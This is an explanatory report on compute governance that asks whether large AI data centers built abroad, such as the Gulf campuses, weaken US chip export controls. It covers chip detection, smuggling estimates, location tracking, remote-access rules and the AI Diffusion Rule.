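# Do AI data centers abroad weaken chip export controls? The warnings of compute governance researchers

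## Why researchers think computing power can be controlled

Compute governance is the practice of steering artificial intelligence through "compute", meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it. The United States has practiced one form of it since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Researchers who see promise in such measures argue that chips, unlike software, are physical objects that a government can find, count and withhold. Companies and governments are now building very large computing sites outside the United States, including those that the Trump administration backed in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2025. It is less clear whether the researchers' argument holds for chips in another country.

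### Chips, clusters and export controls

An AI chip is a high-end processor for AI work in data centers. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images. The H100, from the US company Nvidia, is a common reference point. One chip cannot train a leading model, so developers network thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single system. A cluster usually occupies one data center, because communication between distant chips is slow and wasteful.

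Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, takes far more compute than answering any one user's question. But popular systems have so many users that most AI compute goes into running finished models. A frontier-scale cluster is large enough to train models as capable as the best of its day, and the size required keeps growing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by spending more on bigger clusters.

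Export controls require a government license to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The US rules of October 2022 cut Chinese organizations off from the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software that China would need to make its own. The US also requires licenses for chip sales to some countries it considers partners. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, every chip sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed US approval after the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had capped chip exports to most countries.

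### Four properties of compute

The 2024 paper has nineteen authors, who come from OpenAI, several universities and institutes, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit then based in Oxford. They argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms and human talent, the other ingredients of AI.

Researchers argue that large AI computing sites are detectable because their size makes them easy for outsiders to find. Their example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon Web Services had recently announced. Nvidia's eight-chip machine draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 machines would draw 25.5 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Sites of this class can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their builders must obtain permits and a power supply. Newer projects are much bigger.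 Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at the US developer xAI and a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would draw nearly 200 times as much power as the Amazon cluster.

However, outsiders can detect a cluster of chips but not a single chip. In an appendix that compares compute with uranium, Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to spot at a border than nuclear material because they emit no radiation. An owner could also put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. They add that decentralized training, which splits one training run across several data centers, might make compute harder to detect if it became practical. Satellite images of a building also don't show what its computers are doing, and most large data centers hold general-purpose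 hardware.

Excludability is how reliably someone can keep others from using the chips. Anyone who wants to run a computation must either possess chips or rent time on them from a cloud company. In both cases, whoever holds the chips controls their network connection and so decides who can send them instructions. The crudest way to shut a user out is to unplug the machine. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that while one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. The US government, for example, tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

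Whoever possesses the chips can exclude others from using them, which matters a great deal for clusters abroad. A government that licenses chip exports can refuse a buyer before the sale, but after delivery the buyer controls access to the chips.

Computing power is quantifiable, meaning that people can measure, report and verify it. Inspectors can count chips and judge their quality by operations per second, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, and the speed of their links to other chips. Regulators can therefore set numerical thresholds. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of any single-site cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Regulators cannot track talent in a comparable way, because measures such as citation counts favor older researchers and vary by field, and civil liberties rightly limit how far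 a state may monitor people.

Manufacturers can design around numerical thresholds. Egan recounts that after the October 2022 rules, Nvidia made chips for China that fell just below the controlled specifications but performed about as well as the restricted ones. The government took a year to close the loophole.

Supply chain concentration means that advanced chips depend on very few designers, manufacturers and toolmakers. When the paper appeared, Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data center GPU design. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot enter quickly. Egan gives similar figures for 2025, with about 90 percent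 each for Nvidia and TSMC and a complete monopoly for ASML.

Sastry and colleagues grade compute against the other inputs, and against the trained model that comes out at the end, as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
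| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The grades are the authors' judgments, not measurements. Trained models rate high on concentration because few organizations can produce a leading one, but they score poorly on detection and counting because a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Concentration therefore helps a regulator only when the product is also a physical object that stays in place.

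The authors call the concentration of the chip supply chain a key factor enhancing the other three properties. When nearly all advanced chips come from a handful of factories, an authority can record them at the source instead of searching for them later, and a buyer refused by one supplier has no other to turn to. The authors doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. They also compare the chip trade with nuclear trade, where each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

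This advantage may not last. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China gives it more reason to build a supply chain free of US involvement, and every working alternative to Nvidia, TSMC or ASML would weaken the control that comes from having so few suppliers.

### What governments could do with them

Researchers describe three governance capacities that computing power can strengthen. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation is influencing who gets computing power and for what. Enforcement is preventing or responding to rule violations.

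Detectability and quantifiability mostly help with visibility. Intelligence agencies could estimate a country's AI capacity from the size and power supply of its data centers. Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute and report them to a regulator. The paper also suggests an international chip registry, in which producers, sellers and resellers would record each transfer so that auditors could trace diversion, the unauthorized movement of chips to a buyer or country. Such a registry depends heavily on concentration, since it is practical only if few companies have to take part.

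Governments' ability to allocate compute depends on excludability, meaning that users can be denied access to it. Researchers use "negative redistribution" for policies that make compute harder for particular countries to acquire, such as the US controls on China, and "positive redistribution" for policies that give countries more of it. A government can also steer chips toward medical or climate research, or toward universities that cannot afford market prices.

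Enforcement could mean cutting off a violator's supply or building the rule into the chip. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, describe chips that could form fast connections with only a small number of others. A country could then import them for ordinary use without being able to assemble a cluster for frontier training. No such chips existed when they wrote. Another design would give each chip a digital license that a regulator renews remotely, and a chip with an expired license would slow down or stop. Such mechanisms are appealing for export controls because they would keep working wherever the chip went and whoever owned it. But Sastry and colleagues call them "highly speculative" and their robustness unproven.

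### Limits the authors set on their own case

The paper surveys options more than it proposes a program. The co-authors say that they differ significantly over which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, and that being named on the paper doesn't imply agreement with every claim in it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that several co-authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and they call suspicion about this healthy.

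Some of the limits are technical. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so controls that work on the most advanced models become steadily less effective on less advanced ones. Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. The researchers therefore think compute governance is best suited to dangers from a small number of very large models.

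Other limits are political. A regulator that knows where every large cluster is and what it does would hold commercial and strategic secrets that spies would want. Central control over compute could also be captured by powerful companies, or help an authoritarian government entrench itself. A remote off-switch is a security risk if the wrong person gains access to it.

The paper gives arguments for and against spreading compute across more countries. Its main text presents redistribution as a possible benefit. Richer countries host the vast majority of the big cloud companies' AI data centers, and the paper suggests helping poorer countries build their own, perhaps through joint projects between states. The concerns appear in footnotes. In one, the paper notes that computing capacity in many states could make international coordination harder. In another, it accepts that policymakers might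 reasonably prefer to keep compute in countries with strong state capacity, to prevent misuse or diversion, but objects that this would exclude less developed states.

### The dispersal argument

Nowhere do Sastry and colleagues argue that foreign clusters undo the properties they describe. That argument, which concerns the geographic dispersal of large clusters across many countries and legal systems, has to be put together from their caveats and from later writing. It has three premises:

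1. Controls work by finding, counting and withholding chips.
2. A cluster abroad puts these powers partly in other hands.
3. Contracts and technology do not fully restore them.

Only the claim about finding, counting and withholding is a thesis of the 2024 paper. It restates detectability, quantifiability and excludability in plainer words.

The paper does not conclude that a foreign cluster shifts these powers, but parts of it support that claim. In its account of excludability, whoever possesses the chip has control. An appendix on future research raises "regulatory flight," the movement of activity to places with lighter rules, and suggests that customers may prefer the cloud companies least able to monitor them. Egan, who co-wrote the paper in 2024 and now writes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes closer to that conclusion. She warns that nondemocratic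 countries with capital, energy and flexible regulation are trying to build frontier-scale data centers quickly, and that without adequate safeguards they could surpass the United States in compute. She is concerned mainly with the American lead, and only secondarily with who can switch off a given cluster.

The word "partly" matters in that premise because the company that runs a foreign data center may be American. Richardson and seven co-authors (2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. The US government could press those companies to apply its rules to chips that have already left the country. The figure is an initial estimate from public data, and it is based on the operators' nationality, which does not prove that a government could compel them against the wishes of the host state.

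The 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues supports the claim that technology falls short, but not the claim that contracts do. Sastry and colleagues have little confidence in hardware enforcement. They also write that contracts and criminal law work imperfectly across borders, but that passage concerns the copying of data and ideas, not chips in a building. Doubts about contractual safeguards for exported chips come from the later debate over the Gulf deals, and not everyone in that debate assumed the safeguards would fail. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) treated it as an open question whether Washington had used its considerable leverage to reduce the risks. Egan recommends continuing the Gulf partnerships, provided they include security measures.

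## Finding and counting chips once they are abroad

To keep track of a foreign cluster, a government has to find the site, count its chips and learn what they are used for. A large site is about as easy to find abroad as at home. Counting the chips and checking how they are used are harder abroad, because both depend on the operator's reports and on someone's right to inspect.

### Finding the site

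The five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would draw about 200 times as much power as the Amazon cluster, so it would be hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues mention a much smaller site, a Microsoft data center in Iowa of the type that trained GPT-4, which probably has a capacity of more than 100 megawatts. About 140 data centers of that size existed in 2023, few enough for an intelligence agency to watch them all.

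A satellite can photograph a building in Abu Dhabi as easily as one in Iowa. Records of construction permits and grid connections are less useful abroad, because the host government holds them and may not share them, but analysts can spot a gigawatt campus without them. Smaller sites are harder to spot, and a ten-megawatt hall inside a foreign factory complex could power nearly 8,000 H100s. Spreading data centers across countries would therefore hurt detection more if it produced many small sites than if it produced a few giant ones.

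### Counting the chips

A site's power supply roughly limits how many chips it can run. Five gigawatts could run about 3.9 million H100s, not counting power for cooling, networking and storage. But newer chips draw different amounts of power, and a building may be half empty. A one percent error would be 39,000 chips, nearly twice as many as in the Amazon cluster. Outsiders can estimate a campus's capacity this way, but they would not notice if several thousand chips left it.

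Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual method, dividing a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's. The conversion matters because chips improve quickly. The research organization Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, a rival type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power shipped doubled. So an inspector has to record which chips a site holds as well as how many.

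Chips can be unaccounted for even when the data centers are known, as happened with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites news reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023. Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Finding the gap required import figures and an inventory, because satellite images of the data centers could not have revealed it.

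### How chips go missing, and how many

Diverted chips usually pass through a company that looks like an ordinary customer. The company orders servers in a country where the sale is legal, and brokers forward them to China. In the largest US case so far, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through such a buyer. They allege that the buyer could not have stored or used the quantity it ordered, which a visit to its premises might have revealed.

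Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it leaves out Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centers.

The researchers estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. They first collected allegations from court cases and news investigations, covering nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. They discounted these for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling. They assumed a detection rate with a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate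 fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second calculation starts from the gray market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors by their typical sales, which might be from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each, and adds an estimate of sales that bypass them. The result was 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the two sets of simulations.

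Two earlier estimates came out lower. One is from the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), and the other from an analyst at ChinaTalk. Epoch AI compares all three in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Used the CNAS figure | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
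| Total through 2025 | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The ranges overlap, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled its vendor calculation on the CNAS method. Some of the evidence behind that method is weak. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' reported stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. The researchers described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

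Trade statistics offer another way to estimate smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. National trade records often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling, but a gap this wide supports the view that smuggling is large.

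Every additional buyer or reseller is another company whose owners, premises and orders someone has to check. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Large schemes may be easier to catch, but both cases involve intermediaries, and neither involves a giant campus run by a well-known company. If a hundred resellers in ten countries bought a million chips, inspectors would have to audit a hundred inventories and deal with ten governments, instead of auditing the one inventory of a single operator.

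The US Commerce Department has responded by requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security, cites those countries' "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the required reports are made. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on November 19, 2026. A license lets officials examine a buyer before the sale, but it doesn't show them where the chips are a year later.

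### Registries, inspections and location checks

Sastry and colleagues suggest an international chip registry. In a case like Megaspeed's, it would have listed the company as the owner of 136,000 GPUs, but such a listing is useful only if someone checks that the chips are there, through inspections or some technical means of locating them.

Inspectors also need to look for signs of smuggling. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes an order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site, but their aim was to make sure that the expensive equipment was properly installed.

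Chips can also help establish their own location. In the simplest method, a server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. That may be enough to show that a chip is not in China, but not to identify the building it is in. If a chip stops answering, the inspector can tell that something has changed but not what.

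Nvidia has offered software called Fleet Intelligence that can report where its chips are. It was optional at first, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the records are used in Commerce Department audits and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after shipment. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The requirement does not apply to companies that use their chips only for themselves, or to other manufacturers' chips.

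The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism need not be in the chip, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. These differ greatly in strength, since an attestation relies only on the company's word.

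The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the three bills, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress still had to publish the final text and vote on it.

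The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's expansion of Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it has been used with cooperative customers, and smugglers would try to disable the software or falsify its reports.

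Security is another concern. In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips should have no "kill switches and backdoors" because these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). A kill switch disables a chip remotely, whereas the committee's version of the bill would require only a way to detect diversion. The objection therefore applies less to location checks, although any new channel into a chip needs protection.

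The blogger Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, by contrast thinks the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman points out that the March version counts "periodic" audits as a mechanism. An operator who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Nuclear inspections happen at short notice or at random for this reason. The committee's wording would allow surprise visits but doesn't require them.

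Checks also take up honest buyers' time. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at a US reseller with a base in Malaysia said that customers who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of compliance. He said he would gladly adopt the tracking tool if it helped them win approval.

### What the chips are doing

A reliable chip count makes it possible to calculate the largest training run an operator could carry out. The maximum number of operations in a run is the cluster's top speed multiplied by the length of the run. A cluster at the former US reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed for 90 days, would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve less, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

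This calculation gives an upper limit on how much training the cluster could do, but it does not show what the cluster is doing. The machines could be training a new model, answering questions from millions of users or recommending videos. Sastry and colleagues write that identifying the models in a data center would require its owners to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns. They list privacy-preserving monitoring as one option.

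Enforcing the November 2026 rule already depends on knowing what a data center's chips are used for. The rule requires licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Counting chips does not show whether they run a recommender or a chatbot. Governments rely on the operator's honesty more for information about workloads than for anything else they might want to know about a foreign cluster. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which cloud companies verify who their customers are, to enforce its existing policies.

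### Splitting one training run across sites

Decentralized training differs from geographic dispersal, since the data centers that share a training run may all be in one country. Clusters spread across more countries could still be easy to see, but decentralized training could make even domestic clusters harder to find because no single site would need to be large. Twenty sites with 1,000 H100s each would have as many chips as the Amazon example, but each site would draw only about 1.3 megawatts.

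The main obstacle is slow communication between distant chips, which have to exchange results constantly during training. Developers can reduce this traffic by running many training steps at each site before sharing results.

Google reported in December 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across multiple data centers. That was a frontier-scale run, but it used Google's own fleet and private network, not a hidden collection of small sites. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on machines spread over three continents, using at most 112 H100s at once. These examples are about two years old or more, so developers in 2026 can do at least this much. They show that training across sites works, but not that anyone has trained a leading model on scattered sites too small to notice.

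### From training models to running them

Running a finished model is less demanding on hardware than training one. Copies of a model can work separately, so an operator can place them in different buildings or countries without fast links between them. Sastry and colleagues considered it extremely difficult to detect every computer running a model, since one copy needs relatively little compute. This was one of their reasons for regulating development as well as use.

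A large share of compute goes into running models, so a government that searches for the largest sites can find places capable of training a frontier model but will miss much of the capacity for using one. Smuggled chips that are too scattered to form a frontier-scale cluster can still run models. The distinction between training and running models is also becoming less clear, because much of the work in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, is running the model.

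Large services are still visible because a company with hundreds of millions of users needs big data centers, and Sastry and colleagues do not expect phone chips to run the most powerful models. But as more compute goes into running models, a country's total stock of chips matters more relative to its largest cluster. Estimating that total requires sales records and inventories as well as satellite images.

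## Who can withhold a cluster on foreign soil

A government that has found a foreign cluster and counted its chips may still be unable to cut off anyone's access to it. Sastry and colleagues assume that whoever possesses a chip has both the right and the ability to control access to it. A company that runs its own data center in its home country normally has both. Abroad, it may have one without the other. For example, a contract may give an American company the right to disconnect a customer while the host country's police control the building.

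### Owner, operator, host and exporter

Up to four parties have some power over a foreign cluster. The owner can sell the chips or end a lease. The operator runs the network and the user accounts, so it can cut off a customer directly. The host government can give orders to the owner and the operator, through its courts or by force. The exporting government, here the United States, can refuse to license more chips and punish companies subject to its laws.

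The US government has no staff operating these clusters, so its power over a running cluster depends largely on who operates it. If a US cloud company runs the site, officials can put pressure on its headquarters in the US, where the company has far more to lose than one foreign data center. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy therefore recommend that any very large shipments go to subsidiaries of big US companies or to joint ventures with them. They concede that this does not settle which country has final authority over the AI systems there. US companies also have limited knowledge of what their customers do with the chips.

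A state-backed local firm answers to its own government first, so the United States would have to rely on the terms of the deal. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say these should include legal guarantees from the host government, regular reports on where the chips are, and a duty to ask Washington before transferring them. Such terms make a violation illegal and easier to notice, but they don't let anyone in Washington turn the chips off.

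Host governments also have power over data centers run by US companies, because the sites operate under local law. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that a host government may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change how it runs a site. In the extreme case, it could seize the site. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest dividing chips among several companies, because a state that wanted one enormous cluster would then have to nationalize and combine separate data centers, which "would not be straightforward." The government could still take over each site and use it separately.

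### New chips and chips already delivered

The United States has much more power over chips it has not yet shipped, because a buyer it refuses has few other suppliers, no matter who runs the buyer's data centers. AI chips also need replacing as they wear out or become outdated. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that the chips last three to five years, and they consider the threat to refuse future licenses the US government's strongest tool for enforcing a deal.

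A simple example shows how quickly that threat would work. Suppose a country has 500,000 chips with a useful life of four years, and their ages are evenly spread, so that a quarter of them retire each year. If shipments stop, the country loses 125,000 chips a year and has 250,000 left after two years. The result depends on how long the chips last:

| Useful life | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 3 years |
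|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 333,000 | 167,000 | 0 |
| 4 years | 375,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| 5 years | 400,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

Assuming that chips retire at an even rate probably overstates how quickly refusing licenses would shrink a cluster. A country that has just built its first giant campus has mostly new chips. If all 500,000 arrived in the same year, all of them might still be working two years after a cutoff. An owner who cannot buy replacements also has a reason to keep old chips running longer than usual. Refusing licenses is therefore a slow punishment, especially just after a large delivery.

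Half the original stock is still a lot of computing power. Sastry and colleagues use a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second for an H100 and assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of it. At that rate, 250,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, nearly 30 times their estimate for training GPT-4. Some military work needs far fewer chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, uses 44,000 AMD chips.

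A country under such a cutoff would still fall behind the frontier quickly. If the compute used for leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow sixteenfold in two years while the country's stock halved. That would keep a rival from training the best models, but not from catching up with last year's, so how much it helps depends on which of these worries Washington. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. The country could therefore use an aging cluster to develop dangerous capabilities that were out of reach when the shipments stopped.

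### What the host can do in the meantime

During those years the host government could order the operator to drop its American customers and serve others. It could also use the chips itself, or threaten either step in an unrelated dispute. The Brookings researchers call this problem long-term dependency. If US developers come to rely on data centers in another country, that country gains leverage over the United States, and moving the work elsewhere would be expensive. Excludability would then work against the exporter, because a US president who wanted to refuse new licenses would have to consider how the host might retaliate against American companies' models and customers.

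Power supply could increase this dependency. Large data centers can need gigawatts of electricity, and in parts of the United States a grid connection takes years. Some states are considering moratoriums on new data centers, and some counties already have them. Countries with spare energy, quick permits and sovereign wealth are competing for the same projects. Brookings also notes that the United States still connects data centers to power faster than most countries, so it leaves open how much construction will have to move abroad.

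Besides dependency and foreign jurisdiction, the Brookings researchers list two other risks, theft or sabotage and physical attack. Spies or insiders could steal chips, software or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or tamper with the systems that run it. Stolen weights are especially serious because whoever has them can run the model on other machines, so cutting off the original cluster no longer helps. Physical attacks have already happened. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Such an attack can deny a cluster to everyone, including its owner, and no agreement with the host government can rule it out.

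Brookings has not yet estimated how likely or severe any of these risks are. The paper opens a nine-month research project with funding from Google's charitable arm. The researchers do not think the risks necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable. They expect that to depend on the operator, the kind of work the chips do and the host's relations with the United States.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

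Export controls apply to goods that cross a border, but a customer can use a chip remotely without possessing it, and this has been a gap in the US controls on China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity within a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that Chinese companies accounted for a lot of it.

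Renting out chips also gives a government more control than selling them, because a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip. Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper who had since moved to RAND, argued on the podcast that governments should focus less on chips, which people can smuggle, and more on computing power and who is using it. This works only if the cloud company knows its customers and is willing to turn some away.

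Egan and Heim proposed "know your customer" rules for cloud companies in 2023, modeled on banks' identity checks. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the companies could spot very large customers from information they already have, such as chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips are networked. A regulator could also make access conditional, for instance by requiring a developer to submit an audit of its model. Sastry and colleagues would not leave these decisions to the cloud companies, which earn money by granting access.

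Know-your-customer rules are easier to impose on a US cloud company than on a foreign one, but an exporter can make them a condition of the sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. Applicants must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. The company receiving the chips must also screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorized remote access, so once the chips arrive, the same company holds them and does the screening.

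Congress has been slower to act. The export control law of 2018 does not explicitly address remote access, according to Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), and BIS had not treated cloud services as exports. The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access and impose penalties. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in late June FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still urging its passage (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill but finds the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow (*Remote Access Security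 Act (RASA)*).

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, is weaker. Two House members introduced it in June 2026. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026), so a company could choose not to report a suspicious customer it profits from.

BIS has meanwhile used its existing power over hardware. Since November 2023 it has required a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company's data center is in another country. In May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that the requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The requirement covered chips that Chinese companies buy abroad, but not chips they rent. The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies addresses renting. BIS thus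 controls rentals by controlling chip sales, and it has the most power over data centers that still need more chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to export chips and keep control of them. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a RAND paper published the day after the rule's release, describes compute as the "strategic leverage point" through which the United States would shape the spread of AI. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil, was in the middle tier and faced limits.

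Heim explained the routes into a middle-tier country on the podcast, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give the limit for approved foreign companies:

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 H100-equivalents, with notice to BIS |
| Ordinary licenses | About 50,000 H100-equivalents for the whole country |
| Approved foreign company | About 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027 |
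| Approved company from the US or an ally | 7 percent of the company's AI compute in any one country |

The limit for a foreign company would have left it about a year behind the frontier in 2027. Approved US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in top-tier countries, including the United States. An approved US company needed only one approval to build around the world, whereas a company based in a middle-tier country needed a separate approval for each country. The rule therefore favored operators whom Washington could reach through their headquarters.

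The 7 percent limit also reduced what any single host could seize. A US company with five million H100-equivalents could have put at most 350,000 of them in the UAE. It could have placed 1.25 million in the middle tier as a whole, but only across at least four countries. The rule would therefore have encouraged companies to spread their chips out to avoid depending on one host, which would have meant more sites to inspect and more governments to deal with.

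Once approved, companies also had to account for their chips twice a year, accept inspections by BIS and protect model weights from theft. The rule mostly did not cover remote access, as Heim acknowledged.

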